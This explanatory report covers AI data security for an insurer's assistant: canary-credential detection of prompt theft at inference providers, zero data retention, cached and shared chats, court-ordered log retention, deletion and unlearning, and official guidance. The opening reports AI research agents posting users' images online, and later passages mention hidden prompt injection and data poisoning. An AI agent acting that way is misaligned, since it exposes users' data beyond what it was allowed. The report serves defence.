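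Missing information can also hurt the people whose data has leaked. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its research agents had posted 53 images from users on outside websites. *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Agents Posted 53 User Images Online* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the company could not trace the images to individual users, which makes it hard to warn those affected. OpenAI learned the scale of the problem only after a review of old logs. Removing account identifiers and deleting logs early protect users in most leaks, but would make a case like this harder to investigate.

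The insurer can reduce this conflict by keeping two logs. OpenTelemetry's format lets software store message text separately from the rest of the trace. The insurer could keep times, tool names and error codes for a year, and the redacted text for 30 days in an encrypted store that only investigators can open. If an officer reports a wrong answer or a filter detects abuse, an investigator copies that conversation into a case file before it expires. The 30-day limit is a compromise. If a policyholder complains in the sixth week, the insurer can confirm when the officer asked about her claim but not what the assistant answered.

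## Fake credentials planted in prompts to trace who reads them

Customers can't see who reads their prompts inside an inference provider, unlike the logs at DeepSeek and 302.ai, which were open to anyone. The industrial security company Dragos therefore planted fake secrets in prompts and waited for someone to use them. It sent nearly two million such prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports break-ins at three providers, other theft of prompts, and services that ignored customers' privacy settings.

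### How a planted key reveals a leak

Each prompt contained its own web links and canary credentials, which are planted credentials that guard nothing and report any attempt to use them. The AWS keys among them were genuine, but they opened only empty accounts with full logging. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes the method, which comes down to four steps:

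1. The researchers create a key and a link that exist nowhere else. They record which prompt will carry them, along with the model, the privacy setting and the router (a service that passes customers' requests on to inference providers).
2. They send the prompt once.
3. If somebody tries the key, AWS logs the attempt. If somebody opens the link, the researchers' own server logs the visit.
4. The researchers look up the key or link in their records and find the prompt that contained it.

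Guessing a planted credential is practically impossible. A link ending in 16 random letters and digits, for example, has 36¹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁴, possible endings. A leak from Dragos's own records is more plausible, but it would probably have exposed keys from many services at once, whereas the keys in the largest theft all came from one provider and a few short periods.

A used key identifies the prompt and the route it took, but several companies on that route may have read it. The researchers can narrow this down by comparing routes that overlap. Suppose they send many prompts along each of three routes:

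| Router | Provider | Did anyone use the keys? |
|---|---|---|
| A | X | Yes |
| B | X | Yes |
| A | Y | No |

Provider X is the likely source, because both leaking routes go through it and router A also served a route that didn't leak.

To make such comparisons, the researchers have to know which companies are on each route. They included a link to an image on their own server in each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address. They also sent slightly faulty requests to trigger error messages. Each router wraps the next system's error message in its own, so the final message shows the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

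### What a planted key cannot detect

A thief who reads the insurer's claim letter and ignores the key beside it leaves no sign. Neither does one who saves the key for next year. If a thief copies a share c of the prompts on a route and tries a share u of the copied keys, the chance that n prompts produce at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − cu)ⁿ

Two million prompts over 2,000 routes is an average of 1,000 per route. At that rate, a thief who copies 1% of prompts and tries a tenth of the keys in them has about a 63% chance of setting off an alarm. A thief who never tries a key won't set one off, however many prompts the researchers send, so the three break-ins are a minimum.

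An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because software opens links for harmless reasons, such as checking them for malware. But a single test of a key may be harmless too, since scanners like TruffleHog test keys without changing anything. Dragos's case for theft is strong because the people who had the keys did much more than test them.

### Intruders at three inference providers

Attackers were stealing data from three companies that host models, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft was in mid-July. Dragos has not named the companies.

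In the largest case, the attackers took every prompt that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. These prompts contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, some of them in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. This inference is reasonable, but the provider has not publicly confirmed it.

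The attackers tested some keys within hours, so an owner who revokes a leaked key the next morning may be too late. They made tens of thousands of requests to AWS, in which they listed storage buckets, searched for more credentials, and tried to enable paid AI models and create new users. The new users would have let them keep their access after the owner revoked the stolen key.

One attacker seems to have been inside two of the providers, because someone used keys from both together, almost immediately, from a single rented server. On 1 November, this attacker also began using ARTEX, an AI-driven security testing tool, but only to confirm that keys they already had still worked.

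Real customers, whose prompts went through the same providers, were probably harmed too. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Dragos's view that the attackers almost certainly copied those prompts as well. A real customer's key might have given them access to a database, whereas the planted keys only opened empty accounts.

### Marketplace sellers who logged prompts

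Sellers on an open marketplace for inference can read customers' prompts without breaking into anything. The seller with the lowest price gets the request, and Dragos found that sellers offered models cheaply, logged the requests and collected whatever customers sent. The customer gets an ordinary answer and has no reason to suspect that the seller kept the prompt.

The sellers the researchers traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to the researchers' test server. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, describes the testing of stolen secrets as fully automated. That description fits the break-ins at the providers better than it fits the marketplace.

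Customers could end up on this marketplace without choosing it, because one router was quietly forwarding some of its traffic there. The router's operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped. McDaniel also mentions a seller who added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, so sellers can change requests as well as read them. For the insurer's assistant, an added instruction could be as harmful as a text planted in the index.

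Stolen keys may also help explain the low prices. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, the researchers say that some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys. In that case, someone else is paying for the customer's request.

### Links opened by a Chinese AI laboratory

Between July and October, the systems of a Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. The rate was about two-thirds for prompts marked not to be collected or retained. The privacy settings did not reduce the collection, though the higher rate for marked prompts may only reflect the routes they took.

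Dragos did not name the laboratory in its report, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified it as MiniMax. The visits came two to three days after the prompts, so something must have stored the links. Prompts to American companies that resell the laboratory's models led to the same visits.

In one case, someone posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent it. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it got the complete link elsewhere. KBY Technologies concludes that this person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, but a stored list of links would explain the post equally well.

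The automatic visits stopped on 22 October. The researchers then saw attempts to download private code repositories mentioned in prompts to MiniMax. They also saw traffic from the Moscow region connected with the links, but couldn't confirm that anyone there had opened them.

### How OpenRouter and MiniMax responded

OpenRouter routes requests to more than 600 models from more than 80 providers. On 22 November, it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). Some of these endpoints belonged to providers the researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. It notified potentially affected customers and said the researchers had found no breach of its own systems.

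OpenRouter did not name the three providers it removed, so they may or may not be the three in which Dragos found attackers. The company is adapting Dragos's method for its own regular checks, and it requires validation before an endpoint can regain ZDR status.

Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, argues that this was not a security breach, because the system worked as designed and providers broke their promises. That fairly describes sellers who log prompts, but not the three providers that attackers had broken into.

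*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises the explanation MiniMax published on 24 November. According to MiniMax, a security monitor had extracted links from some requests that other companies forwarded, including requests marked for zero data retention (ZDR). The monitor stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax switched it off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. Apart from the opened links, MiniMax found no sign in the requests it checked that outsiders had received prompts or responses.

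This explains the automatic visits well, and a leak from the security logs could also explain the link in the Feishu chat. But according to The News International, MiniMax did not comment on the chat or the attempts to download code. Deleting the links protects customers from further leaks, and it may also have removed evidence that an outside investigator would need to check the company's explanation.

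Atlas Cloud, an American company that resells MiniMax's models, stopped sending requests to MiniMax and told users of three models to treat every secret they had submitted as exposed.

### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention (ZDR) limits what a provider keeps after processing a prompt. On an ordinary server, the model's software still needs the prompt in readable form during processing, and an intruder who controls the server can copy it then.

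Two breaches that Cornelißen describes show the difference. At the inference provider Together AI, an AI coding agent accidentally published an access token. Outsiders used it to download stored samples of prompts, mostly from four days in June and July, and searched them for credentials. ZDR would have protected customers from this theft if it had kept their prompts out of the samples. Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts.

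From 21 October to 8 November, an attacker who had taken over a server at another provider, Phala, could read requests while the server was processing them. Zero data retention (ZDR) does not prevent requests from being read during processing. Dragos has not said whether either company is among its three.

Zero data retention (ZDR) is worth having because it leaves fewer prompts to steal, but it doesn't protect prompts sent during an intrusion. Moore, quoted by Constantin, writes that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." If an intrusion lasts 18 days and the thief gets both the stored logs and the live traffic, they have 48 days of prompts with a 30-day log and 18 days with ZDR.

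The promise also applies only to the companies that make it. If the insurer's prompt goes through a router and a provider to a laboratory, all three can read the whole prompt. McDaniel argues that privacy settings bind only the router. OpenRouter's ZDR setting is meant to limit requests to providers that have also promised not to keep data, but it can't bind a laboratory that a provider uses without telling OpenRouter.

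A routing fault at the provider Novita sent more MiniMax requests to MiniMax's own service than customers had intended, and Novita warned that others might have read or stored those requests.

Setting names can also mislead customers. OpenRouter lets customers exclude providers that train on their data, but a provider that never trains on prompts may still store them. To exclude providers that store prompts, customers must separately require ZDR or change the data-collection setting from "allow" to "deny".

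As with 302.ai, people who use a finished application may not know that another company handles their prompts. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported on 11 November that the provider Fireworks AI had disclosed its second security incident. The incident exposed customer data and some chats with the AI assistant in Notion, an app for notes and documents. It is unknown whether Fireworks was one of the three providers in Dragos's findings.

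### Direct contracts, protected hardware and self-hosting

The table compares what the insurer could do about each of the three problems that Dragos found.

| Measure | Intruder at the provider | Seller who logs prompts | Laboratory that collects links |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR | Protects past prompts only | Depends on the seller's honesty | Failed for about two-thirds of marked prompts |
| Direct contract with a provider | Doesn't stop the intruder | Works if the provider runs the model itself | Works if the provider runs the model itself and the laboratory isn't the provider |
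| Protected hardware | Works if the insurer checks the server and encrypts prompts for it | Works under the same conditions | Works under the same conditions |
| Self-hosting | Removes the provider, but the insurer has to defend its own server | Works | Works |
| Removing secrets from prompts | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

Dragos considers buying directly from the model provider the least exposed way to use an outside service. The insurer then has to trust one company instead of several. The insurer should ask whether the provider forwards any requests and what its security logs contain, because a sales promise about "prompts and responses" might not cover a list of links. It should ask large companies the same questions. Cornelißen mentions a big American provider that opened a planted link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

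An insurer that wants to keep using a router can at least choose the providers itself, as Rašić advises, instead of accepting whichever is cheapest at the moment. If it allows only one provider, though, the assistant stops when that provider fails. Dragos also recommends checking that a privacy setting changes where requests go.

**Protected hardware.** Some processors keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside a protected area, so that even the server's administrator can't easily read it. The processor also computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a built-in key. The insurer's software compares this hash with the hash of a trusted version. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the protected software can decrypt it. A router can then pass the prompt on without being able to read it.

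The protection is lost if the insurer sends a readable prompt to an unprotected router, even if the provider's server is protected, or if nobody checks the signed hash. Phala specialises in protected hardware, but the server that the attacker took over was running without its full hardening. A customer's software might have refused that server if it had run automatic checks, but a customer who relied on Phala's reputation would have had no warning. A correct hash also doesn't prove that the software is safe, since an approved program may still write prompts to a log. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in the processors.

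If the insurer runs the model on its own machines, it doesn't have to send prompts to other companies. Free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp can run openly available models this way, although Ollama also has a cloud mode that sends the work elsewhere. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, or about $193 a month over three years, before electricity and staff. A company with hundreds of claims officers would need much more hardware.

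Dragos thinks most teams should self-host only for their most sensitive work. The insurer could send general questions about policy wording to an outside provider and keep medical claims on its own server. The insurer would then be responsible for protecting that server and its logs, which a small team may do less well than a large provider.

McDaniel, whose employer sells software for this, recommends blocking keys and passwords before a prompt leaves the user's computer. This is sensible whatever else the insurer does, because a model rarely needs a working key to answer a question. Personal data is harder to remove, but the assistant doesn't need a bank account number to decide whether a policy covers a burst water heater. The software can replace the number with "ACCOUNT-1" and restore it in the answer. It can't hide details that the question is about, such as a flood or a hospital stay.

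### Using canaries to watch a provider

The insurer can plant canary credentials in its own test prompts. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* makes the general case for canaries, which is that companies put most of their effort into preventing theft but also need to know when it has happened, so that they can respond sooner. All three providers in Dragos's findings lacked this knowledge.

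Timing matters because a theft may be brief. If an intruder reads a provider's traffic for four hours and the insurer sends its canaries in one daily batch, the chance that the batch falls within those hours is 4/24, or about 17%. If the insurer sends one canary every hour instead, the intruder will see about four. An intruder who tries half of the stolen keys, chosen at random, would then have a

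1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94

or 94% chance of setting off an alarm. The test prompts have to go through the same router and provider as the real ones, with the same privacy settings, and they should look like ordinary work so that nobody can easily filter them out.

AWS keys attract thieves who want computing power, but someone who steals claim letters may want bank details and phone numbers. The insurer could also include letters from an invented policyholder in its prompts, with a phone number that no real person uses. If a fraudster calls that number, the insurer learns that someone has read the prompt. Some people will dial the number by mistake, so the insurer should count only callers who mention the invented claim.

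An alarm can't protect prompts that the thief has already copied, but the insurer can then stop using the provider, revoke any real credentials it sent there and warn the affected policyholders. To identify those policyholders, it needs a trace log of which router and provider handled each request.

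## Copies that remain after the original is deleted or made private

Deleting a file or making it private doesn't remove the copies that other people and programs have already made. Similarly, an insurer that leaves a provider that leaks data can't take back the prompts it has already sent.

### Private code in Copilot's answers

In February 2025, Lasso, an Israeli firm that sells security for AI tools, announced that Microsoft's assistant Copilot could still retrieve code from GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private (Lasso, 2025). One of the repositories was Lasso's own. Its co-founder Ophir Dror explained in TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had indexed and cached the repository. Making it private blocked public access on GitHub, but Copilot was using Bing's copy.

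Lasso extracted 20,580 deleted or private repositories this way. They affected 16,290 organisations, including Google, Intel, PayPal and Microsoft itself. A copy of Lasso's post in the AI Incident Database lists more than 300 keys and other secrets. The code also revealed the names of more than 100 internal software packages. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of these names, and a company's tools may then install it instead of the internal one.

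Microsoft rated the problem as low severity, according to Enterprise Security Tech, and TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* reports that the company called the caching "acceptable". Within two weeks of Lasso's report, however, Microsoft disabled the links to cached pages in Bing's search results. Removing a link doesn't delete the page behind it, and TechCrunch reported that Copilot could still reach the repositories.

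Microsoft's rating is partly defensible, because the repositories had once been public and anyone could have copied them then. But few people copy a repository that is public by mistake for an hour, and the cache let everyone else copy it months later. Owners could revoke the leaked keys but had no way to take back the code.

### Shared Claude chats in search results

In July 2026, Reddit users found other people's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude by searching the web. Nolan (2026) reported the discovery on 27 July in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*. *Think before you link* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that more than 200 conversations appeared in results from Google, Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo. Some were only weeks old. The conversations reportedly included home addresses and the private keys to cryptocurrency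 wallets.

The users had shared these chats using the "Anyone with a link" option, which saves a snapshot of the conversation at a separate web address. Many probably expected only the recipient to see it. *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic said that nobody can guess the addresses and that it doesn't give search engines a list of them. Android Authority (2026) infers that people may have posted the links publicly, where a search engine's crawler could follow them.

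Notebookcheck reports that the pages lacked a "noindex" tag, which asks search engines to leave a page out of their results. Google says website operators control whether their public pages are indexed. Anthropic could therefore have prevented most of the exposure by adding the tag to every shared page, while users could only protect themselves by not sharing. The search results appeared to be gone by the evening of 27 July.

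Similar things had happened at other companies a year earlier. In June 2025, some users of Meta's AI app seemed not to realise that the conversations they shared appeared in a public feed. The following month, a Google search turned up nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, according to Dataconomy's *ChatGPT conversations are showing up in Google search* (2025). Cox's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* (2025), published five days later, described a researcher who had already saved nearly 100,000. These included what looked like confidential contracts and non-disclosure agreements. Removing a page from Google does not remove the conversation from a collection like this, and the people whose conversations were saved may never learn who has them.

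### A court order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI normally deletes a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. In 2025, a US court stopped these deletions for more than four months. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other news organisations later joined the litigation. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and suspected that deleted conversations might be more likely than others to contain evidence of this.

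On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order*, 2025). OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused within days. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June, reasoning that some users may delete conversations because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

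Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, lists who was affected. Lightcap is OpenAI's chief operating officer.

| Covered by the order | Exempt |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| Developers using OpenAI's models through its API | Developers whose API requests were under zero data retention |

The developers with zero data retention were exempt for a simple reason. OpenAI had never stored their prompts, so it had nothing to keep.

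On 9 October 2025, Wang approved an agreement between OpenAI and the news organisations that ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving the output of certain agreed accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

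The saved data goes back to April, probably because OpenAI's systems still held conversations deleted in the 30 days before the order. If so, by late September the store could hold conversations deleted over 166 days instead of the usual 30. At a steady rate of deletion, a thief could find about five and a half times as much material. OpenAI reduced this risk by storing the data separately and limiting access to a small, audited legal and security team.

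### The dispute over 20 million conversations

The news organisations also wanted to read ChatGPT conversations, including ones that nobody had deleted. They asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, which is 0.5% of OpenAI's logs according to the National Law Review. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed handing over only the conversations that a keyword search linked to the news organisations' articles.

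Wang rejected this in November and ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. Conversations unrelated to the news could still matter because they show what people use ChatGPT for, which bears on whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that users were protected by the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting the plaintiffs' use of the data.

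According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the sample came from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI delivered a first version in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, and Wang called it unusable. In January, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions, and it says it has complied with the order.

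In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the news organisations suing OpenAI asked the court to penalise it (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that it deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and continued deleting after the order of 13 May. They also say OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample because the originals were gone.

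OpenAI rejects the accusations. In its August reply, summarised in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), it accuses the plaintiffs of trying to avoid proving their case. There seems to be no ruling on the penalties yet. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the main question, whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair, was still undecided on 2 November. If the plaintiffs are right about the deletions, some users were told that a court was keeping their deleted chats even though OpenAI had erased them.

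### Deleting the claim letter store by store

Suppose the policyholder in claim 4471 asks the insurer to erase her letter, and the insurer has no legal reason to keep it. The letter may be in all eight of the insurer's data stores and, if a model was trained on it, in that model's weights.

| Where the letter is | What removes it | Does the insurer need a record linking the copy to the letter? |
|---|---|---|
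| Document storage | A delete command, including for earlier versions | No |
| Answer cache | Clearing the whole cache | No |
| Retrieval index | Deleting the letter's chunks, or building a new index | Yes, unless it builds a new one |
| Trace log | Deleting every entry that includes the letter | Yes |
| Evaluation set | Deleting questions based on the letter | Yes |
| Fine-tuning set | Deleting examples based on the letter | Yes |
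| Provider's log | Expiry, or deletion by the provider | Yes, to identify the provider and the requests |
| Backup | Expiry | Yes, to repeat the deletion after a recovery |
| Model weights | Retraining without the letter | Yes, to know which models trained on it |

The source file and the answer cache are the easiest copies to delete, because simple commands remove them. Many storage services also keep earlier versions of the file, which need deleting too. The source file should be deleted first. If an insurer starts by deleting a letter from the index, and its software re-reads the document storage that night, the letter will be back in the index by morning. Clearing the answer cache only means spending time and money to generate some answers again.

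If the indexing software stores the letter's identifier with each of its five chunks, one command can delete them all. Otherwise, an engineer has to search for the chunks by their text. Searching for the bank account number would find the two chunks that contain it, but not a chunk that only describes the flooded kitchen. Some vector databases also mark an embedding as deleted but leave its numbers on disk until a later clean-up, so the engineer has to check that the clean-up has run.

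The trace log is harder to search. An officer who asked "Have we paid for burst water heaters before?" may have received the letter without mentioning claim 4471, so a search for that number could miss the entry. The log therefore needs to record the identifier of every retrieved chunk. If a developer turns the entry into a test question, the question should keep those identifiers, even if the developer has changed the policyholder's name. Deleting the question does little harm to the evaluation, since removing one question out of 500 changes a model's score by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

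If the chunks have no identifiers, the insurer can delete the source file and build a new index from everything else. It can do the same if the index contains summaries that a model wrote from many letters at once, because nobody can remove one letter from a finished summary. A million letters of this length come to about four billion tokens, counting the overlaps. At the price Morris and colleagues paid in 2023, embedding them would cost about $400, plus the cost of running the software. The insurer must then delete the old index, which still contains text from the deleted file.

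**Backups and archives.** Companies often compress old data into large files that are hard to edit. In August 2025, Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, declared in court that he knew of no case in which the company had pulled individual conversations out of its main offline storage. The News Plaintiffs dispute his account. A company that can't find a single record in an archive can't delete it either, and has to wait for the whole archive to expire. Until then, it should keep a list of the identifiers of deleted records. If a server fails and the company restores last month's backup, the deleted records come back, and the software can use the list to delete them again.

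The insurer can avoid the wait by encrypting the files for each claim with a separate key. Destroying that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in backups, as long as no copy of the key survives. Destroying the key doesn't affect readable chunks in the index or entries in the trace log.

Suppose an insurer deletes a policyholder's letter today, but copies remain for 30 days in its provider's log, 90 days in backups, and 400 days in a trace that nobody could identify. The last copy won't be erased for 400 days, so the insurer shouldn't tell her today that the letter is gone.

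### Removing the letter from a trained model

Training on a letter makes small changes to a huge number of weights, and every later step of training builds on those changes, so nobody can find the letter's effect afterwards and subtract it. As with poisoned documents, the reliable remedy is retraining, which costs far less if the letter was used in fine-tuning than if it was used in pretraining. If the insurer fine-tuned a general model on a few thousand examples, it can repeat the fine-tuning from that general model without the letter.

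Developers can instead train the model further so that it stops producing the letter's contents. This is called machine unlearning, and its success is hard to verify. The best comparison would be a model that never saw the letter, but making one requires the retraining that developers wanted to avoid.

Asking the model for the bank account number is a weak test, since a refusal may mean only that the model has learned to refuse. A better test ranks all possible numbers by the probability that the model gives them. There are 100 million eight-digit numbers. If the real one ranks 1,000th, the model will almost never write it, but the chance of such a high rank by luck is

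1,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, so the model almost certainly retains some trace of it. A rank near the middle is reassuring, but only for that wording of the question. A different prompt might still bring the number out.

The test can also give a false alarm. If the policyholder wrote to the insurer twice, the model may have learned her address from the other letter.

### When the insurer has to keep the letter

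Privacy laws favour erasure, but lawsuits and security investigations require evidence. Hugging Face, for example, could not have reconstructed its break-in without logs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, with exceptions that include data needed for a legal claim.

The two duties often apply to different copies. If the insurer suspects fraud in claim 4471, it may have to keep the original letter and move it to a store that only its investigators and lawyers can open. It usually has no such reason to keep the copies in the answer cache, the evaluation set or the general search index. But if the dispute is about what the assistant told the officer, the trace log is the evidence, so the insurer also has to preserve the relevant entries.

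Keeping only the relevant records requires a way to find them. In January 2025, OpenAI told the court that it had no technology for preserving only the conversations that referred to the plaintiffs' articles. The News Plaintiffs now say this was false. In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep everything it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations of people with no connection to the lawsuit. An insurer that has recorded which log entries contain the letter is in a better position to ask a court for a narrower order, because it can preserve the entries for claim 4471 and let the others expire.

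## Government guidance on securing AI data

On 22 May 2025, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the information sheet *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Among other practices, the agencies recommend recording where each copy of a document such as a claim letter goes. The advice has no legal force. They wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The sheet covers training data in detail but contains very little about logs and evaluation sets, and it doesn't mention embeddings or retrieval indexes.

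### Data risks at each stage of a system's life

The agencies follow the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in dividing an AI system's life into six stages: planning, collecting data, building the model, testing it, deploying it, and operating it. The data supply chain, meaning the sources and suppliers of data, poses risks at all six. Malicious changes to data become a risk once an organisation starts collecting it, and data drift becomes a risk once the system is in use.

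In this part of the sheet, the agencies want organisations to test a model again whenever they add new data or user feedback to it, and to protect that data as carefully as the original training data. This rule is more useful than the mapping. If the insurer fine-tunes a model on corrections from its trace log, those log entries need the same protection as training data.

**The data supply chain.** The agencies warn that an organisation can't assume a large web dataset is clean. They cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate that well-timed edits could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. For general web crawls, they suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many websites. They also recommend removing duplicates, and the two measures work best together. If a developer accepts only texts that appear on at least five sites, an attacker could post 50 texts on five sites each and get 250 poisoned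 documents into the data. If the developer then keeps only one copy of each text, the attacker needs 1,250 pages to get 250 documents in. The five-site rule would also exclude a lot of honest text that appears on only one site.

Organisations that use someone else's dataset or model should consider asking for a formal certificate that it contains no known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak guarantee, because a supplier that has failed to detect compromised data can still honestly sign the certificate.

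The sheet's section on maliciously modified data also covers accidental flaws, such as missing dataset descriptions, biased samples and duplicate records. To counter deliberate poisoning, the agencies recommend checking for unusual records before every training run and combining the answers of several models. Combining models helps only if they were trained on different data, since models trained on the same poisoned pages can share a backdoor. The agencies say they can't yet prescribe exact methods for filtering web data.

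### How to tell data drift from an attack

Data drift occurs when the data a system receives changes over time and no longer resembles the data the model learned from. It normally makes the model less accurate. The agencies' examples include a supplier that switches from miles to kilometres, a new type of malware that an antivirus model has never seen, and a merger that changes which files employees open.

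One common measure of drift is the population stability index. An analyst sorts the data into categories and compares each category's old share, p, with its new share, q:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Suppose water damage used to account for 10% of the insurer's claims and now accounts for 30%. The other claims have fallen from 90% to 70%, so

PSI = 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.1) − 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.27

Analysts often treat an index value above 0.25 as a large change. But the index doesn't show the cause, which could be a flood or a gang submitting forged claims.

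The agencies suggest checking how quickly performance changes, because a slow change is more likely to be drift and an abrupt one is more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but two of their own examples of drift, the change of units and the merger, can happen overnight. An attacker can also add false records slowly, and a backdoor with a rare trigger may not affect ordinary performance at all.

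The insurer therefore has to examine the new claims before updating the model. After a real flood, claims should come from many policyholders in the same area and match the weather reports. Forged claims may come from a few upload accounts or list the same bank account for payment. The usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent data, so an insurer that mistakes an attack for drift will train its next model on the forged claims.

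### The ten practices

Three of the ten practices protect the accuracy of data. Organisations should choose reliable sources and record what happens to the data, check files against hashes, and sign both the original data and every revision.

Five practices mainly protect its secrecy:

- Classify data by sensitivity and limit access to it.
- Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
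- Keep it on certified storage devices.
- Use privacy techniques, such as replacing real personal details with invented ones.
- Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.

The remaining two, processing data on trusted infrastructure and repeating risk assessments, support both goals. None of the ten is about keeping data available, for example through backups.

The agencies advise that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, a rule that could protect many derived copies. An embedding is the output of an embedding model, so the embedding of a confidential letter should also be confidential. The same reasoning applies to the assistant's answers in a cache or log. The agencies don't state these conclusions, and an administrator who thinks embeddings are meaningless numbers may miss them.

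The advice on deletion, titled "Delete data securely", explains only how to erase a drive. It doesn't cover finding copies of a record on drives that remain in use, which an insurer would need to do to delete a policyholder's letter at her request.

### What the sheet leaves out

The table applies the sheet to the insurer's eight data stores. The general advice on access and encryption applies to all of them, so the second column lists only more specific advice.

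| Store | Specific advice | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Document storage | None | Keeping permissions the same in every copy |
| Retrieval index | None | Permission filters, planted texts and recovery of text from embeddings |
| Provider's log | None | What an inference provider keeps and who can read it |
| Trace log | Record the path of data through the system; monitor inputs and outputs | Protecting the resulting log |
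| Evaluation set | Keep it separate from training data; compare test data with training data to detect drift | Keeping the answers secret |
| Fine-tuning set | Sign it and clean it before training | Finding passwords and keys in it |
| Answer cache | None | Deciding who may receive a stored answer |
| Backup | None | Deleting records that a recovery brings back |

The agencies could have covered embeddings in 2025, since Morris and colleagues had published their inversion results two years earlier.

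### Later guidance on indexes and logs

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* fills much of the gap on retrieval indexes. It covers unauthorised access, leaks between groups that share a database, planted texts and the recovery of text from embeddings. In one example, a job applicant hides instructions to an AI recruitment assistant in white text on a white page. OWASP recommends access rules inside the vector database, separate sections for different groups, checks on the source of each document, unchangeable logs of what the system retrieved, and software that detects hidden text.

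The entry lists only these general access rules to prevent text from being recovered from embeddings, and no specific remedy such as added noise or encrypted search.

OWASP updated its list of the ten main LLM risks in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the entry on embeddings fell from eighth to ninth place, with its scope unchanged. The lower rank is weak evidence that the danger has fallen, because 75% of the ranking's weight comes from a vote among practitioners and only 25% from data on 7,714 incidents. Prompt injection ranked first overall but wouldn't have made the top ten on incident data alone. Thefts of embeddings may also be missing from the data because victims don't notice them.

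OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* lists 21 data risks. One entry covers logs, which can leak data when monitoring collects too much, and another covers the security of vector databases.

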